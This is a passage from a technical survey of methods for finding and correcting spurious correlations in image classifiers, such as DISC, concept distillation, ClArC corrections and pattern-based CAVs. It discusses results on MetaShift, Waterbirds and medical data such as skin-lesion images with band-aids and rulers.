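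As an example, take a layer with three units that respond to a cat's shape, a bed and a curtain, each with the value 1 if the thing is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. There are two environments with 50 cats and 50 dogs each, and none of the dogs is near a bed or a curtain. At the start of training the network gives both classes a probability of 50%. Each cat picture then pushes the "cat" weights by 0.5 times its activation, because the probability should be 1 and is 0.5. The dog pictures push by −0.5 times their activation, which is zero here. Averaging over the 100 images gives:

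| Concept | Cats with it, environment 1 | Cats with it, environment 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape | 50 | 50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Bed | 45 | 5 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.0100 |
| Curtain | 15 | 5 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |

The cat's shape has the highest score in both environments, but its sensitivity is zero because the score does not vary.

### Blending the concept into the other classes

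Wu and colleagues add beds to the dog images rather than removing beds, citing earlier work in which removing spurious features reduced accuracy. For each class, DISC draws concepts from those that the class dominates, with probabilities proportional to their sensitivities. In the example, beds get 94% and curtains 6%. The curtain's scores differ by a quarter as much as the bed's, but the variance squares this ratio, so DISC draws the bed sixteen times as often.

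DISC then blends an image $x_c$ of the chosen concept with a training image $x$ from another class:

$$x' = \lambda x + (1 - \lambda)\, x_c$$

The mixed image keeps the label of $x$. The number $\lambda$ is random and averages 0.5, so a typical result looks like a double exposure of a dog and a bed, labeled "dog". After enough of these images, the bed no longer helps to tell cats from dogs. DISC recomputes the sensitivities in each epoch, and the mixture of concepts changes with them.

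The trigger is therefore a continuous weight with no threshold. That avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but it also means that the correction never stops. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if all the sensitivities fell to a hundredth of their value, DISC would go on blending exactly as before. Even in unbiased data it would blend in whichever concepts happened to vary most. (PEEL, by comparison, stops when no edit has a larger effect than harmless ones.)

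### Results on MetaShift, Waterbirds and satellite images

*MetaShift* (2022) contains 12,868 sets of natural photographs from 410 classes, with each class shown in different contexts. Wu and colleagues used it for a small task of classifying cats and dogs. The training images show 231 cats on sofas, 380 cats on beds, 145 dogs with benches and 367 dogs with bikes. The test images show 201 cats and 259 dogs, all with shelves, so worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two classes' accuracies.

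They also used Waterbirds, the FMoW satellite images (62 types of buildings and land use, with world regions as groups) and a set of skin lesion images. The table shows some of the results, with worst-group accuracy in the first three columns and AUROC, which is explained below, in the last.

| Method | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.1% | 63.7% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
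| Standard training with data augmentation | 65.7% | 76.4% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 64.7% | 75.6% | 30.0% | 45.5% |
| Group DRO | 66.0% | 90.6% | 30.8% | 36.4% |
| JTT | 64.6% | 86.7% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| DISC | 73.5% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 55.1% |

On MetaShift, DISC beat the next best method by 7.5 points. The test set is so small that each accuracy has a standard deviation of about three points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. Group DRO predictably did little here, because beds appear only with cats in the training set and reweighting the groups cannot produce a dog on a bed. DISC can create that combination because it adds beds from outside the training set.

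However, the test images contain no beds, sofas, benches or bikes, so they show how well a classifier does without its usual cues but not whether a bed would still mislead it.

On Waterbirds, DISC scored 88.7%, 1.9 points below Group DRO. Wu and colleagues gave more weight to the minority groups there to get more stable results. This requires knowing the groups, although later papers list the score as a result without group labels. Upweighting minority groups without DISC got 76.2%, so the blending probably still contributed a lot. On FMoW, DISC's lead of 0.4 points over standard training with augmentation is much smaller than the variation between runs.

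### Why the skin-lesion scores fall below chance

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%. The classifier with standard training got 36.4%, which is worse than guessing.

In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labeled skin-lesion photographs for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. In the original data, these artifacts correlate only modestly with malignancy. Bissoto and colleagues then divided the images into "trap sets", in which the correlations are stronger and have opposite signs in the training and test images.

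Suppose rulers appear next to 80% of the malignant lesions and 20% of the benign ones in the training set, and these percentages are swapped in the test set. A classifier that looks only for rulers has an AUROC of 80% on the training images. On the test images, it ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one only if the malignant one has a ruler and the benign one doesn't, which happens in $0.2 \cdot 0.2 = 4\%$ of pairs. Another 32% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is $4\% + 16\% = 20\%$.

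At 55.1%, DISC's classifier was thus no longer dominated by the artifacts, but it was hardly better than guessing. The comparison with other methods also overstates DISC's advantage, because Wu and colleagues gave the methods that need group or environment labels the labels for only one of the seven artifacts, hair. Those methods had no labels for the other six, and in UrbanCars, labels for one of two concepts already left the other uncorrected.

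Bissoto and colleagues raised a small ResNet-18's score on such a split from 44.7% to 62.4% by replacing everything outside the lesion with the average training image, which requires an outline of each lesion. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) reports that a method built around the artifacts scored 74% on a trap test, compared with 58% for standard training.

### How much the measure contributes

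To find out which parts of DISC matter, Wu and colleagues replaced them one at a time:

| Version | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend in random concepts | 64.5% | 85.9% | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| Give less weight to images with sensitive concepts, no blending | 62.5% | 81.4% | 32.0% | 35.9% |
| Compute the sensitivities once and keep them | 68.3% | 86.5% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
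| Full DISC | 72.6% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 55.1% |

(The MetaShift result for the full method is slightly lower here than in the main comparison.)

How much the bias measure helps depends on the dataset. On MetaShift, random concepts brought no improvement over standard training with augmentation, so the choice of concepts seems to account for the whole gain. On skin lesions, random concepts produced nearly two thirds of the gain, possibly because blending in arbitrary colors and textures makes small artifacts harder for the classifier to use. On Waterbirds, the measure added only 2.8 points.

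With fixed sensitivities, results on FMoW and skin lesions were worse than with random concepts. Wu and colleagues found that the associations with the highest initial scores disappeared while others grew stronger, much as happens in UrbanCars when a method corrects only one of two associations.

### Checking the flagged concepts

In the skin-lesion data, Wu and colleagues compared the concepts that DISC flagged with how strongly the artifacts were actually associated with malignancy. They measured that association with Cramér's V, which for two yes-or-no variables is the absolute value of the correlation coefficient. It was 0.411 for rulers, 0.215 for ink and 0.184 for gel bubbles. None of these artifacts is in the concept bank. The concepts with the highest total sensitivity over training were "dotted" (0.056), "stripes" (0.032) and "stained" (0.030). Wu and colleagues match these to the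 artifacts by appearance, and the marks on a ruler do look like stripes.

This match is encouraging but loose. If "dotted" stands for bubbles and "stained" for ink, the order is wrong, since the weakest of the three artifacts has the highest sensitivity. With dozens of textures to choose from, some resemblance is easy to find. Dermatologists also look for dots and streaks in the lesion itself, so some of the flagged concepts could be partly core features.

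Wu and colleagues also removed true concepts from the bank to see whether DISC would find substitutes:

| Data | Removed | Top three before | Top three after | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, cats | Sofa, bed | Wrinkle, bed, curtain | Fireplace, bedrooms, paisley | −0.2 points |
| Waterbirds, landbirds | Bamboo, forest | Bamboo, forests, flowerpot | Canopy, ground, plant | −0.9 points |

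A substitute works if its CAV is similar to that of the missing concept. Such substitutes were easy to find in the experiment because the bank still contained "bedrooms", "bedclothes" and "headboard". An artifact that resembles nothing in the bank would be a harder test.

During training, the average sensitivity of the top three skin-lesion concepts fell almost to zero with DISC, while it rose and stayed high with standard training. In their slides, Wu and colleagues describe this kind of stability across subsets as a necessary condition for an ideal model. It isn't sufficient, because the sensitivity comes from the gradient of the loss, which also shrinks when a network fits all its training images, including exceptions it has memorized.

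### When spurious concepts are stable and core features vary

DISC equates "spurious" with "varies between environments". Wu and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions DISC has a lower test error than standard training, but the theorem takes this premise for granted. It assumes that:

- the network has already learned all the concepts, and a linear model combines them;
- core features have the same distribution in every environment, and each contributes only a little;
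- no spurious concept occurs in more than one class, and how often each occurs varies between environments by at least a fixed amount;
- the classes are balanced, the noise is Gaussian, and there are few spurious concepts and many training images.

Waterbirds violates the third assumption, since both kinds of birds appear on both backgrounds. The theorem also doesn't show how much lower the error is.

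The premise can fail in two ways. In the earlier example, suppose 25 of the 50 cats in each environment lie on a blanket and none of the dogs do. The blanket's score is 0.125 in both environments, so its variance is zero and DISC ignores it, although the network may well use it. DISC would also miss a watermark on every image of a class, for the same reason. If the blanket is conspicuous, the clustering might separate the cats with blankets from the others, which would make the score vary. But with only two or three clusters per class, the most prominent differences determine the clusters, and weaker ones can end up evenly spread. On Waterbirds, the clusters only partly captured the backgrounds.

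Conversely, a core feature can vary between environments. Suppose one environment has mostly close-ups, and whiskers are visible on 40 of its cats but on only 10 of the cats in the other. The scores are 0.2 and 0.05, and the sensitivity is 0.0056, more than half that of the bed. DISC would then blend whiskers into pictures of dogs and teach the network to ignore a good sign of a cat. Whiskers aren't in the concept bank, but "ear", "paw" and even "cat" are, and Wu and colleagues used all six categories for MetaShift. None of these concepts ranked in the top three for cats.

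A better way of clustering cannot fully solve this. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that images and labels alone do not determine which features are stable. Their example has two features. Over the whole data set, the shape of a digit matches the label 75% of the time and its color 85% of the time. There are at least two ways this could come about:

| | Shape matches, environment 1 | Shape matches, environment 2 | Color matches, environment 1 | Color matches, environment 2 |
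|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is the stable feature | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Color is the stable feature | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Pooling the two environments gives the same distribution of images and labels in both cases. Any method that uses only the pooled data must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Lin and colleagues tested this with EIIL, which infers environments from a first network's mistakes. It reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when color was. IRM, which received the true environments, got 66.4% and 84.7%.

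DISC also infers its environments from a first network, so it needs outside knowledge to get around this result. Some of that knowledge comes from the user's choice of categories. On Waterbirds, DISC could not flag "bird" or "beak" because Wu and colleagues had left out the category that contains them.

### Putting concept sensitivity into the loss

If a person already knows the spurious concept, there is no need to infer it from variance. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, in *Concept Distillation* (2023), start from a trained network and a concept that the user supplies as example images, such as patches of color. They then fine-tune the network with an extra term in the loss:

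$$L = L_o + \lambda\, \big|\cos(\nabla_a L_o,\; v)\big|$$

Here $L_o$ is the original loss, $\nabla_a L_o$ its gradient with respect to the activation $a$, $v$ the concept's CAV and $\lambda$ a weight. The extra term is zero when a small step along $v$ doesn't change the loss. The absolute value keeps training from overshooting and creating the opposite bias.

They also apply the penalty at a middle layer by clustering the activations of each class and replacing $L_o$ inside the cosine with the average squared distance from the image's activation to its class's cluster centers. Because a biased network may not represent the concept well, they compute the CAV from the activations of DINO, a large network trained on many unlabeled images. A small additional network maps DINO's activations to those of the biased network.

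One of their tests used a version of ColorMNIST in which every digit has its own color in training and the colors are reversed in the test set. Because each digit's color stays the same throughout training, variance across environments would not reveal the color bias. Test accuracy was 0.1% with standard training. The penalty with cluster centers raised it to 27.0%, adding DINO raised it to 41.8%, and adding a loss term from earlier work raised it to 50.9%. The best of the three earlier methods they compared reached 31.0%.

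The large network has to be less biased than the one it corrects. When Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with a small network trained on partly biased digits, accuracy was 40.5% with 5% biased images and 23.2% with 90%, which is worse than using no second network.

They also tried a more realistic task, predicting gender from faces when the women in the training set are young and the men old. On a test set with old women and young men, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.0%. The TCAV score for age fell from 0.78 to 0.13, which they read as a large drop in sensitivity. But an irrelevant concept should have a score near 0.5. A score of 0.13 means the slope was negative for 87% of the images, so age may still matter in the other direction. A score near 0.5 can also be misleading. On ColorMNIST, the score for color was 0.52 before the correction, even though the network relied on color almost completely,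 so the accuracies are better evidence that the method works.

### Later methods on the same data

Several later methods did better than DISC on its own version of MetaShift:

| Method | Group labels for tuning | MetaShift | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | No, but used in training on Waterbirds | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| *Decompose-and-Compose* | Yes | 78.3% | 92.3% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | Yes | 81.2% | 93.0% |
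| SAGE | No | 79.1% | 89.5% |

*Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) splits each training image into the pixels that matter most to a network with standard training and the rest. It combines the important part of one image with the rest of an image from another class, then refits the last layer. The important part could be the animal or the bed, so the method tries both assumptions and keeps the one with the better worst-group accuracy on validation images. Those images supply the outside knowledge that Lin and colleagues' proof requires.

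*Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) introduces Diffusion Driven Balancing, which uses a segmentation model to find the animal in a picture and Stable Diffusion to replace it with one of the other class, leaving the background unchanged. The method keeps an edited picture only if the original network's prediction changes and the new animal is responsible. On MetaShift, this check removed 299 of 400 pictures in which a dog was supposed to become a cat, often because the dog was tiny or not visible. The remaining images are much closer to real photographs of cats on benches than DISC's double exposures are. The user has to name the object to replace ("animal") but doesn't have to list possible backgrounds.

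SAGE, the method by Luo and colleagues that generates images for rare clusters, also got a slightly higher AUROC on the skin lesions, 57.8% against 55.1%, though both results vary by two to three points between runs. SAGE forms its clusters within each class, so on MetaShift it generates more cats on sofas and more dogs with benches, but it isn't designed to generate dogs on beds. It still beat DISC by 5.6 points on MetaShift, so a high score on these test images doesn't require breaking the link between beds and cats.

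Unlike DISC, none of these three methods names the concept it corrects. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) still uses concepts, but replaces the fixed bank with clusters of image regions, so no one has to guess in advance what the bank should contain. The method helps less on CelebA and colored digits, where the spurious concept doesn't occupy its own region.

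## Suppressing artifacts in skin lesion classifiers

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes close-up photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists take through a special magnifier. One of its collections, ISIC2019, has 25,331 images in eight classes, including melanoma and melanocytic nevus (an ordinary mole). Researchers didn't plant the artifacts in these images. They come from everyday practice, and Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe which lesions they go with:

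| Artifact | Lesions it goes with |
|---|---|
| Band-aids | Benign lesions; in ISIC2019, the labeled ones all appear with nevi |
| Rulers | All classes, but especially malignant lesions |
| Skin markers (ink) | Malignant lesions |
| Reflections | Mostly benign keratosis, a harmless growth |

A related artifact is the colored patch, which comes from SONIC, a collection of benign lesions. Some of the "band-aids" and "patches" in different papers are probably the same objects.

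Associations between artifacts and benign lesions are the most dangerous. If a classifier treats a band-aid as evidence against melanoma, it may label a melanoma next to a band-aid as harmless, and the patient may go without treatment. How often this would happen seems to depend on the classifier. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) pasted patches onto malignant lesions that their classifier had recognized, and it then misclassified 74.9% of them. But the network Le and colleagues trained recognized malignant lesions about equally well with and without a patch.

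Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, cut band-aids out of ISIC2019 images and pasted them onto test images. This lowered the accuracy of two networks by only five points, averaged over all eight classes. The drop may be larger for melanomas, because a band-aid that pushes predictions toward "nevus" doesn't lower accuracy on images of nevi.

### Finding the artifacts and the affected images

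*Reveal2Revise* is a cycle for finding and correcting such associations. In its original form from 2023, it had four steps: reveal the bias, model it, revise the classifier and evaluate it again. Pahde and colleagues extended the cycle so that it also helps to label the affected images:

1. Look for suspicious behavior in explanations of the classifier's outputs.
2. Compute a CAV for the artifact from a few images that show it.
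3. Use the CAV to retrieve more such images, correct the labels by hand, and compute the CAV again.
4. Mark where the artifact is in each image.
5. Correct the classifier.
6. Measure its accuracy and its sensitivity to the artifact, and start over if necessary.

The explanations come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides a class score among the units of each layer, working backward until every pixel has a share, called its *relevance*. Pahde and colleagues compute pixel relevances for all images of one class and look for clusters of images with an unusual relevance pattern.

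Clustering images by the relevance of their pixels revealed black circles from microscopes, which are always in about the same place. Rulers can lie anywhere, so images with rulers didn't form a cluster at the pixel level, but they did at a middle layer, where each unit's relevance no longer depends on the position in the image. The same method revealed band-aids among the nevi, and reflections and skin markers among the benign keratoses. Clustering the units instead of the images revealed units that respond to rulers, white hairs and a bluish tint.

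A person still has to look at each cluster, since an unusual pattern can also be a rare but valid sign of disease. Artifacts that are too common can also escape notice. When Pahde and colleagues planted an artificial signal in half of the heart recordings of one class, the affected recordings didn't stand out. They found the signal by other means, such as grouping the recordings of that class into typical patterns.

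For step 3, they score each image by $v \cdot a(x)$, where $v$ is the CAV and $a(x)$ is the image's activation. An annotator then checks the highest-scoring images that have no artifact label. They tested the ranking with average precision, which is 1 if all images with the artifact come before all others. In the best layers of a VGG16, an older image network, the CAV's average precision was 1.00 for band-aids and 0.93 for rulers, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the best single units. Some of the highest-scoring images without a ruler label did contain a ruler.

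To find the artifact in an image, they apply LRP to the score $v \cdot a(x)$ instead of a class score, then threshold the resulting heat map to get an outline. For inserted timestamps, the overlap with the true outline (shared area divided by combined area) was as high as 0.68. For inserted microscope circles, it was at most 0.16, because the networks responded to the edge of the circle and not to the black area around the lesion.

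### Three corrections along the artifact's direction

*Class artifact compensation* (ClArC) is a family of corrections that use the CAV. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, describe the two older versions, which both set an activation's component along the CAV to a fixed value $\mu$. For a CAV $v$ of length 1, the new activation is

$$a' = a + (\mu - a \cdot v)\, v.$$

*Projective ClArC* (P-ClArC) does this when the trained classifier is used, and $\mu$ is the average of $a \cdot v$ over clean images. The projection from the first section is the special case $\mu = 0$. Suppose $v$ is $(0, 1)$ and the second unit averages 1 on clean images and 4 on images with a band-aid. P-ClArC changes the activation $(2, 5)$ of an image with a band-aid to $(2, 1)$. Plain projection would give $(2, 0)$, which may be far from any activation the later layers processed in training.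 However, P-ClArC also changes a clean image's activation from $(2, 0.5)$ to $(2, 1)$. If the second unit also carries information about the lesion, P-ClArC removes that information.

*Augmentive ClArC* (A-ClArC) does the opposite during a short additional training phase. Here $\mu$ is the average over images with the artifact, so in the example every training image gets a 4 in the second unit. The unit then no longer helps to tell the classes apart, and training should make the later layers depend on it less. But the later layers can also keep much of their weight on the unit and compensate for the constant 4 by changing a constant of their own. A band-aid then still affects the output after this training. P-ClArC needs no such training, but without it the network can't learn better features.

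Dreyer and colleagues' own method, *Right Reason ClArC* (RR-ClArC), penalizes the sensitivity itself. It adds a term to the loss for the additional training:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \Big( \nabla_a \big[\, c \cdot f(a) \,\big] \cdot v \Big)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss, $f(a)$ the vector of class scores, $c$ a vector with one number per class and $\lambda$ the penalty strength. The expression in the large parentheses is the slope from the TCAV score. TCAV uses only the sign of this slope, while RR-ClArC uses its size. In the toy classifier with the score $a_1 + 0.5\,a_2$ and $v = (0, 1)$, the penalty is $0.25\,\lambda$. If the weight on $a_2$ were 0.001 instead of 0.5, the penalty would be almost zero.

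The vector $c$ determines which classes to correct. To correct all of them, Dreyer and colleagues set each entry to 1 or −1 at random for every image, because if all entries were 1, a band-aid that raised the score for "nevus" as much as it lowered the score for "melanoma" would add nothing to the penalty. To correct a single class, they set its entry to 1 and the others to 0. In one test on ImageNet, they inserted timestamps into pictures of tench, a kind of fish. A-ClArC and P-ClArC reduced accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", for which digits are a core feature. RR-ClArC avoided this when they applied it only to "tench".

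During this training, the layers up to the one with the CAV stay frozen because the artifact's direction could otherwise change. Computing the extra gradient made training a VGG-16 about 20% slower.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the corrections on ISIC2019 with an artifact that is hard to see. They replaced the last two or three bits of each pixel value with a hidden message in images of one class. Each cell shows the accuracy on clean test images, followed by the accuracy when all test images contain the message:

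| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% / 34.9% | 81.8% / 56.8% | 84.2% / 62.9% |
| P-ClArC | 75.1% / 49.0% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 19.7% / 29.6% |
| A-ClArC | 75.2% / 49.5% | 77.1% / 65.0% | 77.7% / 72.8% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3% / 57.0% | 78.5% / 71.2% | 78.7% / 75.6% |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on ISIC images with the artifact, as it did on three other data sets (once in a tie). It lowered accuracy on clean ISIC images by two to six points. As a side effect, P-ClArC made the EfficientNet nearly useless.

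After RR-ClArC, the VGG-16 had a TCAV score of 0.49, close to the 0.5 that Dreyer and colleagues expect from a network without the bias, but the hidden message still lowered its accuracy by 17 points. The score reflects only the sign of the slope along the CAV, not its size or the slope in other directions.

### Why a classifier's weights can miss the artifact

All three corrections depend on how closely the CAV matches the change that the artifact causes in the activations. The usual CAV comes from the weights of a linear classifier, but the direction that best separates two sets of images may differ from the direction that leads from one set to the other.

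Suppose a band-aid adds 1 to the first of two units, and bright lighting adds 2 to both:

| Image | Activation | First unit minus second |
|---|---|---|
| No band-aid, dim | (0, 0) | 0 |
| No band-aid, bright | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Band-aid, dim | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Band-aid, bright | (3, 2) | 1 |

The band-aid's true direction is $(1, 0)$. But the first unit alone doesn't separate images with a band-aid from those without, since a bright image without one has a higher value than a dim image with one. Subtracting the second unit cancels the lighting and separates the two groups perfectly. A support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier for this purpose, therefore gives the direction $(1, -1)$, 45 degrees from the true one.

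This can make a correction fail. If the class score is $a_1 + a_2$, its slope along $(1, -1)$ is zero, so RR-ClArC would apply no penalty even though the band-aid raises the score by 1.

Pahde and colleagues avoid this by reversing the regression. Instead of predicting the artifact label $t$ (1 with the artifact, 0 without) from the activations, they predict each unit's activation from the label. The slopes form the *pattern-based CAV*:

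$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} = \bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}}$$

For a yes-or-no label, this is the difference between the two average activations. In the example, it is $(2, 1) - (1, 1) = (1, 0)$, the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs also handle units on different scales correctly. If one unit's values become a thousand times larger, so does the artifact's effect on it, but the unit's weight in a logistic regression becomes a thousand times smaller.

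The lighting cancels only because it is equally common with and without band-aids. Otherwise the direction would partly represent lighting, just as the averaged "grass" direction partly represented dogs. Real band-aids appear with nevi, so comparing images that have band-aids with all other images would mix the band-aid direction with whatever distinguishes nevi from other lesions. Comparing nevi that have band-aids with nevi that don't would avoid this.

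Dreyer and colleagues measured how well the CAVs match the true direction by inserting an artifact into images and recording how the activations changed. In a VGG-16, the cosine similarity between the CAV and the average change was above 0.9 for pattern-based CAVs and below 0.6 for CAVs from four kinds of linear models. The similarity was lower for changes in individual images, partly because an artifact is sometimes barely visible, like a black timestamp on a dark background.

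In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues tested how this affects RR-ClArC. They inserted timestamps into 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019. When every test image had a timestamp, a VGG16 classified 28% of them correctly. Correcting the model with an SVM's direction raised this to 36%. Using the pattern-based CAV raised it to 69%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 80%. On a ResNet18, the pattern-based CAV also did better than the SVM's direction (73% against 59%), but accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%.

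The advantage didn't carry over to real band-aids. With band-aids pasted onto the test images, a ResNet18 got 79% right with or without correction, and an EfficientNet dropped from 82% to 79% with the pattern-based CAV. Pahde and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to how little the band-aids had affected these networks before correction. They also note that their automatic method for cutting out the band-aids makes mistakes. For a VGG16, the band-aid's share of the relevance did fall, from 51% to 31%.

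The SVM's direction is still better for telling whether an image contains an artifact, because this requires separating images with the artifact from images without it. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend an SVM for retrieval and a pattern-based CAV for correction.

### Results on four medical tasks

They tried the whole cycle on three collections of images and one of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Each data set also received an inserted artifact, so that they could measure the corrections precisely:

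| Data set | Task | Artifacts already present | Inserted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | Eight kinds of skin lesions | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black microscope circle in 20% of melanoma images |
| HyperKvasir | Disease or no disease in the digestive tract | Insertion tubes | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
| CheXpert | Enlarged heart in chest X-rays | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |
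| PTB-XL | Heart conditions in ECGs | None listed | Constant signal in one channel for 50% of one class |

For the images they used a VGG16, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. They compared the ClArC methods with *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR), an older method that penalizes the gradient at the artifact's pixels and needs an outline of the artifact. The table again shows accuracy on clean images, then on images with the inserted artifact:

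| Network and data | No correction | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ISIC2019 | 85% / 25% | 42% / 58% | 82% / 64% | 82% / 73% |
| VGG16, HyperKvasir | 97% / 67% | 78% / 88% | 96% / 95% | 97% / 96% |
| VGG16, CheXpert | 83% / 53% | 77% / 78% | 83% / 82% | not tested |
| ResNet50, ISIC2019 | 87% / 28% | 82% / 59% | 86% / 76% | 84% / 51% |
| ResNet50, HyperKvasir | 97% / 62% | 83% / 92% | 97% / 96% | 97% / 82% |
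| ResNet50, CheXpert | 81% / 44% | 72% / 76% | 82% / 79% | not tested |
| ViT, ISIC2019 | 81% / 27% | 81% / 30% | 81% / 31% | 77% / 59% |
| ViT, HyperKvasir | 93% / 42% | 93% / 43% | 93% / 42% | 92% / 54% |
| ViT, CheXpert | 80% / 25% | 80% / 32% | 80% / 31% | not tested |

RR-ClArC worked well on the two older networks. P-ClArC reduced the VGG16's accuracy on clean skin lesion images from 85% to 42%. Applying it only to images that meet a condition, such as containing the artifact, can prevent most of this loss. On the ECGs, the inserted signal had raised the false alarm rate for the affected class to 43%. P-ClArC lowered it to 2% and RR-ClArC to 9%, without reducing accuracy on clean recordings.

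On the ViT, the ClArC corrections hardly helped. RR-ClArC reduced the measured slope along the CAV from 1.47 to 0.00 on ISIC2019, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The circle probably also changes the activations in directions other than the CAV. RRR, which doesn't use a CAV, reached 59%.

RRR's figures in the table rely on exact outlines of the artifacts, which Pahde and colleagues had because they inserted the artifacts themselves. Outlines from step 4 of the cycle worked just as well for the VGG16 on ISIC2019 (73%), even though they covered little more than the edge of the circle. They worked less well for the ResNet50 (43%, against 51% with exact outlines).

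None of these results shows whether a correction would stop band-aids from causing the network to miss melanomas. The inserted circle causes the opposite error, false alarms, because it is associated with melanoma. In the uncorrected VGG16, it raised the share of other lesions labeled as melanoma from 4% to 88%. Pahde and colleagues list no accuracies for corrections of the real artifacts.

### Dropping images with colored patches

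Xiang and colleagues leave the training procedure alone and change the data, as Discover and Cure does, but they remove images instead of adding blended ones. Their method, S²COPE, uses a model that describes images in words. For each unlabeled image $x$, the model writes 16 descriptions. A fixed CLIP model turns each description $c$ into a vector $t_c$ and each image into a vector $v_x$, and the description gets the score

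$$R(c, x) = \log \frac{\exp(t_c \cdot v_x / \tau)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(t_c \cdot v_{x'} / \tau)},$$

where the sum runs over a batch of images that includes $x$ and $\tau$ is a constant. "A photo of skin" would score low on a skin lesion because it fits the other lesions too. Xiang and colleagues then train the model to make high-scoring descriptions more likely, and repeat the procedure ten times.

They trained it only on photographs of plants and animals. When they applied it to 29,967 ISIC images, its descriptions included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although nobody had told it about patches. The classifier in this experiment is a logistic regression on how similar each image is to the concepts from these descriptions, according to CLIP. To correct it, they:

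1. group similar concepts into clusters and keep the ten clusters that best predict whether an image belongs to the SONIC collection;
2. score each training image by its strongest match with any of the ten;
3. set a threshold so that the share of flagged images equals the share of descriptions that mention a patch;
4. drop the 6,463 flagged images and train the classifier again.

Of the images the method flagged, 95.5% had a patch, and it found 83.4% of all images with patches. The patch-induced error rate is the share of correctly classified malignant lesions that the classifier gets wrong after someone pastes a patch onto them. This rate fell from 74.9% to 59.9%, so most of the errors remain.

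One likely reason is that the method makes patches rarer but leaves them a reliable sign of a benign lesion. Judging by the detection rates, about 1,200 images with patches were still in the training set, and the lesions in them are benign too. Pasting patches onto malignant training images, as Le and colleagues did, would break this association.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing patches. Nearly all the dropped images show benign lesions, so dropping them also raises the proportion of malignant ones, as it did in Le and colleagues' experiment. Dropping the same number of benign images without patches would have separated the two effects, but Xiang and colleagues list no such test. The two error rates also cover somewhat different images, because each includes only the malignant lesions that its classifier recognized before the patch was added.

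Choosing clusters in step 1 requires labels that show which images come from the patch collection. Anyone with these labels could simply drop all the affected images, whereas the method misses a sixth of them. The method would be more useful for an artifact without labels, but a person would then have to notice a phrase like "orange circular marker" in the list of concepts and recognize that it has nothing to do with the disease.

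## Correcting only the images that meet a condition

P-ClArC changes the activation of every image, including those without the artifact, and Pahde and colleagues note that this can make a network worse on images without it. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting only the images that meet a condition.

Their example is a classifier that has learned to recognize horses by the hurdles they jump over. Hurdles are often striped, so the direction for "hurdle" in the network's activations overlaps with the one for "stripes". Stripes are spurious for horses but a core feature for zebras, so the classifier may no longer be able to tell the two apart if a projection removes the stripes from the activations for every image. Applying the projection only when the classifier predicts "horse" and the picture contains a hurdle preserves the stripe information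 for most zebras.

### The condition function

Let $C$ be the set of known artifacts. A *condition function* $r$ assigns to each image $x$ the artifacts to remove from it, so $r(x)$ is a subset of $C$ and is often empty. Bareeva and colleagues list five possible conditions, from coarse to fine:

| Condition | The correction starts if |
|---|---|
| Predicted class | the network's answer is a class associated with the artifact |
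| Artifact presence | a detector finds the artifact in the image |
| Artifact relevance | an explanation method, such as a heat map, indicates that the artifact contributed to this answer |
| Prediction strategy | the image's activations or relevances fall into a cluster that someone has marked as undesirable |
| Expert decision | a person decides to correct after looking at the explanations |

They tested only two conditions, predicted class and artifact presence, and the combination of the two. They detect each artifact with a linear SVM on the activations of the last convolutional layer, where they also apply the correction.

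The method, *Reactive ClArC* (R-ClArC), needs no training of the classifier itself. It works in two passes:

1. Run the image through the network, and keep the output and the activation $a$ at the chosen layer.
2. Compute $r(x)$. If it is empty, return the output unchanged.
3. Otherwise, correct $a$ for the artifacts in $r(x)$ and run the remaining layers again.

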